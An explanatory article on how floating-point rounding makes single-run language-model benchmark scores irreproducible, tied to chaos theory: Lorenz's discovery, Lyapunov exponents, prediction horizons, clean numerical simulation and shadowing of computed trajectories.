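# Rounding Error, Chaos and the Reproducibility of Single-Run AI Evaluations

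## How do computers round numbers, and how does a language model earn a benchmark score?

Researchers compare AI language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score can change even when the model, questions and settings stay the same and deliberate randomness is off (a setting called temperature 0). The score can differ when the model runs on a different type or number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, or when it handles more questions at once.

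The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits of each number, and two machines can round the same calculation differently. Scientists ran into this problem long before language models existed. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a rounding error grows until the computed path no longer resembles the true one, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. It is harder to say whether generated text has a comparable limit, because that depends on how computers round, how a model produces an answer, and how a benchmark scores it.

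### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a significand, which holds its leading digits, and an exponent, which places the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example. A format that keeps three decimal digits can store both 1230 and 23.4 exactly, as 1.23 × 10³ and 2.34 × 10¹. Their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the format rounds it to 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

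Real formats count bits instead of decimal digits. Four of them matter for this subject:

| Format | Significant bits | Exponent bits | Rounding unit | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 5 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.00049 | 4 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 24 | 8 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP64 | 53 | 11 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

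The leading significant bit of a normal binary number is always 1, so the computer does not store it. BF16 can therefore fit a sign bit, eight exponent bits and eight significant bits into 16 bits.

The rounding unit, written u, is the largest relative error that rounding to a format can make. For a format with p significant bits it equals 2⁻ᵖ. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, explain where the guarantee comes from. IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, requires each basic operation to behave as if the processor first computed the exact result and then rounded it. With rounding to the nearest available number, this gives

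computed(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u,

and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division, as long as the result is neither too large nor too tiny for the exponent. The guarantee is less secure on AI hardware. Boldo and colleagues warn that machine-learning chips often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it hard to prove anything about a calculation that runs on them.

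BF16 is very coarse. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so rounding a value between them to the nearer one can change it by up to 0.0039. The gaps widen as the numbers grow. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers. Google proposed the format despite this coarseness because its engineers had found neural networks far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the precision of the significand. BF16 covers almost the same range as FP32 in half the memory, whereas FP16 only goes up to 65,504. Yuan and colleagues describe BF16 as the commonly adopted precision for running language models.

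### Why the order of addition matters

In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic. The computer rounds after every addition, so a different grouping means rounding different intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this non-associativity with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0.

In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1.0 brings the total to 1.0043. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125, and 1.0043 is slightly past the midpoint, so it rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0027 to 1.0 first gives 1.0027, which is below the midpoint and rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0016 then gives 1.0016, which also rounds down to 1.0. In FP32, both orders give about 1.0043 because FP32 numbers near 1 are 65,536 times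 closer together.

Higher precision makes such differences smaller and rarer but does not eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues give another example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The result is 0.2 if 0.1 and −0.1 are added first, but it differs in the last bits if 0.1 and 0.2 are added first, in FP32 as well as in BF16.

Rounding can also discard a small term when it is added to a large running total. In a 2018 post on the two 16-bit formats, Higham sums the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, whose true total grows without limit. In BF16 the computed total stops growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because every later term is less than half the gap to the next number the format can represent. In FP32 it stops at 15.404, after about two million terms. Adding the small terms together first would give a different answer.

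### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text; OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, puts the average in English at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Writing an answer means repeating one cycle:

1. The software splits the prompt, meaning the text of the question and any instructions, into tokens.
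2. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of learned weights and, in an operation called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. One passage through the whole stack is a forward pass.
3. At the end of the forward pass the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
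4. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. A decoding rule chooses one token.
6. The chosen token joins the context, and the cycle starts again from the longer text. It stops when the model chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Rounding happens throughout, notably in the long sums of the second step. Each number that a matrix multiplication outputs is a sum of products, and at a width of 768 that sum can have 768 terms. A chip can group those terms in a huge number of ways, and the grouping it uses depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it processes together.

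The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the cycle with the prompt "So long and thanks for". An imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model chooses "all", that word is added to the prompt, and "the" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.77. Every later probability therefore depends on the words already chosen as well as on the original prompt.

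Softmax has a simple formula. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At T = 1, a logit one unit higher makes a token about 2.7 times as probable. Lower temperatures increase this ratio. If the textbook's four probabilities were computed at T = 1, then the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 at T = 0.5, and to 0.95 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software picks the token with the highest logit instead. This is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, call the simplest decoding strategy.

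The alternative is sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. It can do this with a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. In the textbook example, "all" covers 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, so a draw of 0.60 selects "the". A pseudorandom generator computes its numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same series of draws.

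### Benchmark runs, single runs and pass@1

In a benchmark run the model receives N questions and writes one answer to each. A grading program marks every answer right or wrong, and

score = number of correct answers / N.

Each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics test and 0.2 points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The settings of a run include the prompt wording, the temperature and a cap on answer length. Yuan and colleagues set the cap at 32,768 tokens for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and at 2,048 for other models. A reasoning model can therefore take tens of thousands of cycles to produce one answer.

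One pass over the benchmark, with one answer per question, is a single run. Yuan and colleagues describe two common practices: a single run with greedy decoding, or sampling at a temperature above zero with several attempts per question. The figures that researchers report for sampling need a definition. Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt at question i succeeds. Pass@1 is the average of pᵢ over all the questions, and researchers estimate it by averaging the scores of several runs. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, which for independent attempts at question i is

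1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ.

A question with pᵢ = 0.3 contributes 0.3 to pass@1 and 0.76 to pass@4. Comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@4 would therefore mislead.

Under sampling, a single run is a noisy estimate of pass@1 because each question gets only one draw. Greedy decoding seems to remove the noise. If the model always writes the same answer to a question, every pᵢ is either 0 or 1, and a second run would repeat the first. Sampling with a fixed seed also seems repeatable, because the same seed gives the same draws, which select the same tokens. Many researchers therefore report one run with a fixed seed to save computing time.

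Companies that sell access to models promise different degrees of reproducibility. Cohere tells developers that the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, but warns that later updates to a model may change this. OpenAI offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for a fixed seed and identical settings, and returns a code, the system fingerprint, that lets developers notice when the company has changed its configuration. Microsoft cautions that outputs can still vary when the seed and fingerprint match. Anthropic notes in the documentation for its programming library that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

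Both arguments for repeatability assume that the forward pass yields logits that are identical in every bit each time. Neither a fixed seed nor temperature 0 ensures this. A seed can fix the random draw at 0.60, but whether that draw selects "the" or "your" still depends on the computed probabilities. Temperature 0 makes the model take the token with the highest logit, but rounding can still change the logits.

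### A weather model and a text generator in the same words

Mathematicians have a general vocabulary for processes that move forward step by step. Mainieri, Cvitanović and Spiegel, in *Go with the flow*, a chapter of an online textbook on chaos, define a dynamical system as a space of possible states together with a rule that takes each state to a later one. When time moves in steps, the rule has the form

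xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ),

where xₜ is the state at step t and f is the update rule. The sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is a trajectory. If the rule always takes a given state to exactly one next state, the system is deterministic.

What counts as the state is partly a choice. Mainieri and colleagues point out that today's temperature is not enough to predict tomorrow's, so a forecaster has to include conditions at many points across the planet. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, apply the same vocabulary to language models, with the prompt as the starting state. The two cases line up as follows:

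| | Weather model | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature, pressure and wind at many points | All the tokens so far |
| Starting state | Today's measurements | The prompt |
| Update rule | Equations of motion and heat over a short time step | Forward pass, choice of a token, addition to the context |
| Trajectory | The forecast, step by step | The growing text |

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes text generation as a path through states, which can be either discrete tokens or the continuous numbers that the model computes before it chooses each token. Jaca and colleagues mostly follow the continuous numbers. This choice matters because a continuous number can change by a tiny amount, while a token either stays the same or becomes a different one.

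In the table above, one step is the generation of one new token. A step could also mean the passage of data from one layer to the next within a single forward pass. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate processes. Each layer has its own weights, so data meets a new rule at every layer, whereas the same model generates every token.

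Sampling makes the text generator a stochastic system, whose next state depends partly on chance. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) models it this way. However, the numbers from a seeded random number generator only appear random. If the system's state also includes that generator's internal value, the current state determines the next one and the system is deterministic again.

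The computer applies a rounded version of f in both columns of the table. Changing the machine or the order of addition gives a different rounded version, so two runs from the same starting state can differ slightly after one step. Later steps may shrink or enlarge that difference. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast.

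## How long can a computed path of a chaotic system be trusted?

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found by accident how quickly a rounding error can grow. He was using twelve equations to simulate a simplified atmosphere on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a desk-sized computer. Margaret Hamilton and later Ellen Fetter programmed it for him (*The Hidden Heroines of Chaos*, Quanta Magazine, 2019). The machine stored each number to six decimal places but printed only three to save space.

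In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (2005) recalls repeating part of a run to examine it in more detail. He stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. The two printouts agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The difference doubled roughly every four simulated days until no resemblance remained, some time in the second month. Lorenz had suspected a weak vacuum tube, but that would have caused a sudden break.

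Popular accounts often give the digits, but they differ. The number is .506127 shortened to .506 in the American Physical Society's account and 0.785329 shortened to 0.785 in an interview with Lorenz in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, so the digits are probably only illustrations. Lorenz described the discovery at a conference in Tokyo in November 1960, according to Quanta Magazine, though many accounts date it to 1961.

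The timing fits the size of the error. Rounding to three decimal places changes a number by at most 0.0005. An error of that size grows to about 1 after eleven doublings, which take 44 days at four days each.

### What Lorenz showed in 1963

To study the effect in a simpler setting, Lorenz took three equations from work by Barry Saltzman on a layer of fluid heated from below. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, writes them in a form equivalent to

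dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz,

with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. Here x measures how strongly the fluid circulates, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz started from (0, 1, 0) and advanced the equations in time steps of 0.01. The solution swung back and forth with slowly growing strength until about step 1,650. After that the circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals, although the equations contain no randomness.

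Lorenz also gave a general argument linking irregular motion to sensitivity. A trajectory that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already visited. If small differences always stayed small, the trajectory would then closely follow its earlier path, and the motion would be periodic or nearly so. A bounded trajectory that never settles into such repetition must therefore be unstable, meaning that some nearby trajectories move away from it.

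To measure this instability in the three equations, Lorenz recorded each peak value of z and plotted it against the next. The points lay close to a single curve with two branches, both steeper than 45 degrees. He idealised the curve as a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below 1/2, and otherwise subtracts its double from 2. Under this rule a small error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps.

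Lorenz concluded that nobody could predict the weather in the sufficiently distant future by any method without knowing the present conditions exactly. His evidence for the three equations was one finite computed solution, which he did not regard as a mathematical proof. He also did not know whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries for the real atmosphere.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

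To calculate the limit for a particular system, we need to know how fast errors grow in it. Take two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, and let δ(t) be the distance between them at time t. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(δ(t) / δ₀).

The inner limit makes the starting error vanishingly small, and the outer limit averages its growth rate over a very long time. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability* that a system with d variables has d Lyapunov exponents. A small sphere of starting states turns into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the rate at which one of its axes stretches or shrinks. The fastest-growing axis soon dominates, so the largest exponent determines how fast two typical nearby trajectories separate. The system is chaotic if this exponent is positive.

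While the error remains small, it grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ exp(λt).

Suppose a forecast is useful only while its error stays below a tolerance Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀).

The error doubles every ln 2/λ units of time. In Lorenz's weather simulation, a doubling time of four days corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 per day. The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so dividing that error by 1,000 adds 6.9/λ to the horizon, however long it was before. In Lorenz's simulation, that is about 40 days.

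The formula applies only while the error stays small. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that it strictly holds only when both δ₀ and Δ are infinitesimal. For a simple system such as Lorenz's three equations, in practice the error must stay much smaller than the region in which the trajectory moves. An error that approaches the size of that region saturates, meaning it stops growing exponentially, because two states in the region cannot be further apart than its width. By then the two trajectories are about as far apart as two states picked at random from the region.

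It also uses an average growth rate, which can be misleading over a short period. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with Lorenz's three equations. A small ring of starting states hardly spreads if it starts in one part of the region, but in another part it soon scatters so widely that prediction is impossible. Weather services therefore run a set of forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting conditions. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a relatively predictable state.

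### Two worked examples

The simplest example is the map

x → 4x(1 − x),

which takes a number between 0 and 1 to another number between 0 and 1. Writing x as sin²(πy/2) turns it into Lorenz's idealised doubling rule for y. The average growth factor is therefore 2 per step, and λ = ln 2. Starting the map from 0.4 and from 0.401 gives:

| Step | From 0.4 | From 0.401 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
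| 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.1507 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.9984 | 0.9994 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.0255 | 0.0090 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.3577 | 0.1375 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.2979 | 0.9974 | 0.70 |

The difference does not double at every step, and it shrinks between steps 2 and 4. But over ten steps it grows about 700-fold, compared with 1,024-fold for ten exact doublings. By then it is too large to keep doubling.

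Each doubling moves the error up one binary digit, so the computed value loses one correct bit per step on average. In a format with p significant bits, the initial rounding error is about 2⁻ᵖ, and it grows to the size of x itself after about p steps, which is 8 steps in BF16, 24 in FP32 and 53 in FP64.

The computer also rounds at every later step, but this shortens the horizon by only about one step. An error made at step 1 doubles one fewer time than the initial error, an error made at step 2 doubles two fewer times, and so on. If each error is at most 2⁻ᵖ when it arises, their total after k steps is less than 2 × 2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵖ. This is twice the bound for the initial error alone, which is the same as one extra step of doubling.

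For the Lorenz equations λ is about 0.906 per time unit, so an error doubles every 0.77 time units. The horizon for an initial error of 2⁻ᵖ and a tolerance of 1 is p × ln 2/0.906:

| Format | Significant bits | Horizon of the map, in steps | Horizon of the Lorenz equations, in time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| FP16 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| FP32 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| FP64 | 53 | 53 | 41 |

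Each additional bit extends the horizon by one step in the first case and by 0.77 time units in the second, however many bits the format already has. Moving from FP32 to FP64 makes the rounding unit more than 500 million times smaller but extends the horizon of the Lorenz equations by only 22 time units.

Limited precision also makes computed trajectories repeat, as Lorenz noted in 1963. A computer can represent only finitely many states, so a bounded trajectory must eventually return to one it has already visited and then repeat forever. BF16 has about 16,000 numbers between 0 and 1, so a trajectory of the map computed in BF16 must start repeating within about 16,000 steps. The exact map has trajectories that never repeat. Lorenz thought the problem negligible in practice when the number of possible states far exceeds the number of steps in the run.

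### Precision and reliable time in practice

The 41 time units for FP64 are slightly optimistic, because the calculation starts with a single error and ignores the ones that follow. Wang and Li (2014), in *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision and the Lyapunov exponent*, included them. They treated the rounding error at each step as random, let it grow at the rate λ for the rest of the run, and added up the contributions. Their result for the reliable computation time is

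T = (ln B / λ) K + C,

where K is the number of significant digits and B is the base in which they are counted, 10 for decimal digits and 2 for bits. The constant C depends on the length of the time step, the tolerance and the typical size of the variables.

Shijun Liao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already fitted the formula T ≈ 2.5K − 4.26 to numerical experiments on the Lorenz equations with K decimal digits. The theoretical gain per digit, ln 10/0.906, is 2.54, very close to the fitted 2.5. Wang and Li's estimate of C, −3.12, is about a quarter smaller in magnitude than the fitted −4.26. FP64 carries about 16 decimal digits, so Liao's formula gives a limit of about 36 time units. Earlier experiments had put the limit at about 35.

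Wang and Li compared the theory with experiments on five chaotic systems. Converted to time gained per bit, the results are:

| System | λ | Gain per bit, experiment | Gain per bit, ln 2/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.906 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Chen | 2.027 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Rössler | 0.076 | 9.10 | 9.12 |
| Coupled Lorenz | 11.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Lü | 1.380 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Lyapunov exponents in this table differ by a factor of about 150, and the prediction holds for all of them. An extra bit of precision adds about 150 times as much trustworthy computed time in the Rössler system as in the coupled Lorenz system.

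### Truncation error and rounding error

Wang and Li's formula covers only rounding error. Simulations of continuous motion have a second source of error, because a computer has to advance the equations in steps of some finite length h. One way to take a step is to use a Taylor series:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + x′(t)h + x″(t)h²/2 + … + x⁽ᴹ⁾(t)hᴹ/M!.

The exact series has infinitely many terms, and leaving out those after order M causes truncation error. Shorter steps or more terms reduce it. Rounding error comes from the number format and remains even if the mathematical method is exact. The map 4x(1 − x) and a language model producing tokens have no truncation error because both move in separate steps by definition.

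Qin and Liao (2017), in *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations*, showed why a simulation has to control both. They set r to 23 in the Lorenz equations, a value at which the solution eventually settles at one of two resting points. With FP64 and a standard fourth-order method, the resting point the computed solution reached kept changing with the step length, however short the steps were.

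They then nearly eliminated truncation error by using a Taylor series of order 200, still in FP64. Changing the number of parallel processes on one laptop could send the solution to the other resting point, as could moving the program from the laptop to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer with the same number of processes. Qin and Liao attribute this to tiny differences in rounding that the equations then amplified. With 512 digits and a Taylor order of at least 130, every run ended at the same point, regardless of the computer or the number of processes.

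Results like these led to a dispute over whether computed chaos means anything. In a 2008 comment quoted by Qin and Liao, L. Yao and D. Hughes argued that chaotic results were merely numerical noise, unrelated to the solutions of the equations. Lorenz replied that a computed solution can converge to the true one over any finite period, although confirming this for a long period might be utterly impractical.

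### Clean numerical simulation

Liao's method for obtaining such solutions is "clean numerical simulation", which he proposed in 2009. Li and Liao (2016), in *Clean Numerical Simulation*, describe it as a combination of known techniques:

1. Choose how long the trajectory has to remain accurate.
2. Use a Taylor series of high enough order to make truncation error negligible over that period.
3. Store every number with enough digits to make rounding error negligible too.
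4. Repeat the calculation with even smaller errors, and trust the trajectory only for as long as the two runs agree.

The longest of their examples is a solution of the Lorenz equations:

| System | Time reached | Taylor order | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz equations | 10,000 | 3,500 | 4,180 |
| Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star's orbit in a galaxy | 2,000 | 70 | 140 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 1,000 | 80 | 300 |

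For the Lorenz equations, Liao and Wang checked their result with a second run that used a method of order 3,600 and 4,515 digits of precision. Li and Liao estimated that the result was reliable for more than 300 times as long as one from a conventional method in FP64. Liao's fitted formula gives a horizon of about 10,400 time units for the 4,180 digits used in the first run, so that precision was close to the minimum required.

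According to Wang and Li, using n times as many digits makes a computation about n times slower and takes more memory. On that basis, a computation with 4,180 digits would be about 260 times slower than one with the 16 digits of FP64, before counting the time needed to calculate 3,500 Taylor terms at every step. Researchers also have to choose the number of digits in advance. The trajectory fails before the end if they choose too few, and unnecessary digits waste time and memory.

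The second run is necessary because a simulation can look accurate when it is not. For the three-body problem, Li and Liao first tried a symplectic integrator, a method designed to conserve energy. In FP64 the total energy stayed correct to within 10⁻⁸ up to time 1,000, but the orbits depended on the step length. Runs with steps of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ separated at about time 270, and runs with steps of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ at about 310. With 300-digit arithmetic, Taylor series of orders 70 and 80 gave the same position at time 1,000 to 16 digits.

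Clean numerical simulation removes errors made by the computer, but not errors in measurement. Li and Liao's calculations begin from starting values that are exact by definition. In the Hénon–Heiles system, Liao found that changing one starting coordinate by 10⁻⁶⁰ produced a completely different orbit. Nobody could measure a real star's position that accurately, so the method gives the true solution of the equations but cannot predict a real star's orbit over the same period. Long-run averages sometimes remain reliable after the computed path stops being accurate.

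### A horizon that smaller errors may not extend

For Lorenz's three equations, reducing the initial error always lengthens the horizon, though only slowly. In a 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed that the horizon may have a fixed limit in some fluids with motion on many scales, from large weather systems down to tiny eddies, however accurate the starting data.

The reason is that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Palmer explains the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features, but errors in those features may double in half the time. The improvement then adds only 3.5 days to the forecast. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would give a horizon of only

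7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

The total is finite because each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. If errors doubled equally fast at every scale, each halving would add another seven days and the horizon could grow without limit, as in ordinary chaos.

Turbulence theory gives a similar sum. Valadão and colleagues use the standard estimate that an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. If an error takes about one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large, the time it takes to spread from the smallest conceivable eddies to the largest is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or about 2.7 turnover times of the largest eddies.

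This appears to contradict the horizon formula, which allows any horizon if the initial error is small enough. Valadão and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that, in turbulence, the formula applies only to errors smaller than the velocity of the smallest eddies. As a rough example, they take wind of 10 metres per second and a length of 1 kilometre, which give a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) of about 10⁹. By their formulas, the smallest eddies then move at about 6 centimetres per second and turn over in about 3 milliseconds. Since λ is roughly one divided by that turnover time, each additional bit of accuracy below 6 centimetres per second extends the forecast by about 2 milliseconds.

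Above that velocity, the growth rate falls as the error gets larger. Valadão and colleagues therefore replace the single λ with the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of error. *Beyond chaos* (2025) explains that a strictly fixed limit, one that remains even as the initial error shrinks to zero, would require the ordinary Lyapunov exponent to become infinite. In real air the exponent is enormous but finite, because viscosity stops eddies from becoming arbitrarily small.

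The evidence for such a limit is good but incomplete. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* records the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 calculation, which is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a distribution of energy typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found support for the limit in idealised atmospheric simulations and in operational weather forecasts, but considered it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid flow, have such a limit. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested the strict form of the claim on the three-dimensional equations, even numerically. Valadão and colleagues worked with a shell model, which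 keeps the range of scales but leaves out the spatial layout of the flow.

Estimates of how far ahead actual weather can be predicted are nonetheless fairly consistent. Lorenz suggested a limit of about two weeks in the 1960s, and Quanta Magazine reports that a 2019 study put it at 15 days, however good the data and methods become.

Forecasting models do not always reproduce this behaviour. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial difference between pairs of forecasts 1,000 times smaller. The small-scale errors still grew rapidly in physics-based models, especially at high resolution, but not in Pangu, an AI weather model. Palmer attributes this to the data used to train such models, which already contain small-scale errors about as large as they can get, so the models never learn how those errors grow. Close agreement between two runs of an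 AI weather model is therefore weak evidence that the weather itself is predictable.

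## What remains reliable after the exact path is lost?

Even in FP64, a calculation that doubles errors at each step loses the true trajectory after about 50 steps. Yet studies of chaos often draw conclusions from hundreds of thousands of computed steps. In *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (1987), Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi asked whether such studies are valid. One defence is that a computed trajectory may follow a true one that started from a different point. Another is that averages over a long run may be right even when the individual states are wrong.

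### Shadowing

A true trajectory that stays close to a computed one is called its shadow. It may start from a slightly different state. Suppose a computer starts the map x → 4x(1 − x) at 0.4 and rounds every new value to three decimal places:

| Step | Rounded calculation | True trajectory from 0.4 | True trajectory from about 0.3997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.4000 | 0.3997 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.1536 | 0.1545 |
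| 4 | 0.998 | 0.9984 | 0.9980 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.0255 | 0.0320 |
| 8 | 0.434 | 0.3577 | 0.4347 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.2979 | 0.0670 |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.8366 | 0.2500 |

By step 11 the rounded calculation is far from the true trajectory that starts at the same point. But at every step it stays within 0.0015 of the true trajectory shown in the last column.

To find that shadow, take the final rounded value, 0.250, and run the map backwards. Each value has two possible predecessors, so choose the one closer to the rounded calculation. This works because differences that grow going forwards shrink going backwards. For a rule that exactly doubles every difference, with each computed step off by at most ε, the shadow is never further away than

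ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε.

The map in the table stretches differences unevenly, and hardly at all near 0.5, so the exact path that shadows the computed one differs from it by up to three times the largest rounding error.

Systems with several variables usually stretch differences in some directions and shrink them in others. Hayes and Jackson's *A Fast Shadowing Algorithm for High Dimensional ODE Systems* describes a method that corrects a computed path by working backwards in time along the stretching directions and forwards along the shrinking ones. It repeats the correction until the remaining error at each step is close to machine precision.

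Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved the shadowing lemma for uniformly hyperbolic systems, where the stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly separated everywhere. For any distance δ, however small, there is an ε such that every computed trajectory with an error below ε at each step stays within δ of some true trajectory forever.

Most chaotic systems that scientists study are not uniformly hyperbolic, so Hammel and colleagues used a computer to look for shadows. They iterated x → 3.8x(1 − x) from x = 0.4 for ten million steps on a Cray X-MP supercomputer, and proved that a true trajectory stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one throughout. Their proof used interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the exact value.

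They also conjectured that a calculation with step error ε typically has a shadow that stays within √ε of it for about 1/√ε steps. Using the rounding unit for ε gives about 95 million steps in FP64, 4,096 in FP32 and 16 in BF16. Two more bits of precision would double the length of the shadow but would add only two steps to the prediction horizon of a map that doubles errors at each step. However, *Shadowing in linear skew products* (Tikhomirov, 2014) gives evidence that the conjecture does not hold for systems with more dimensions.

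The 1987 theorem allows the shadow to start at a different point from the computed trajectory, which researchers sometimes miss. In *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016) computed the same map in two algebraically equivalent ways, as rx(1 − x) and as r(x(1 − x)). By step 51 the results were so far apart that at least one had to be more than 10⁻⁸ from the true trajectory starting at 0.4. They concluded that the theorem fails on modern computers, but their experiment does not contradict it, because the shadow need not start at 0.4.

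### When shadows fail

Some higher-dimensional systems do have long shadows. Hayes and Jackson tested a system with 180 dimensions and a step error of about 10⁻⁴. An error of that size normally grows to the size of the system in about 9 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ), but the shadows lasted about 50. A glitch is a point beyond which no true trajectory stays close to the computed one.

Tim Sauer, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke found that glitches can come early when one of the Lyapunov exponents, measured over short stretches of the trajectory, fluctuates around zero. Differences in the corresponding direction then alternately grow and shrink, so neither working forwards nor working backwards keeps the correction small along the whole trajectory. *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability* describes the severe case, in which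 the number of directions in which differences grow changes along the trajectory and no true trajectory of reasonable length lies near the computed one.

A long shadow is therefore plausible for some systems but unattainable for others. Even a perfect shadow might be an unusual trajectory whose averages differ from those of almost all others.

### Why averages can survive

Scientists often want an average rather than a particular state. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) gives the example of a hundred programs that solve the Lorenz equations up to time 100. The programs may produce a hundred different values of x, y and z, but there is some hope that they agree on the average of x².

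This hope rests on the idea of an invariant measure, which is a distribution of states that the update rule leaves unchanged. Imagine a million copies of a system, each in a different state. Applying the rule moves every copy, but if the copies follow an invariant measure, the share of them in each region stays the same. For the map 4x(1 − x), the relevant measure has density

1 / (π√(x(1 − x))).

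It puts about 20% of the copies below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9 and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6.

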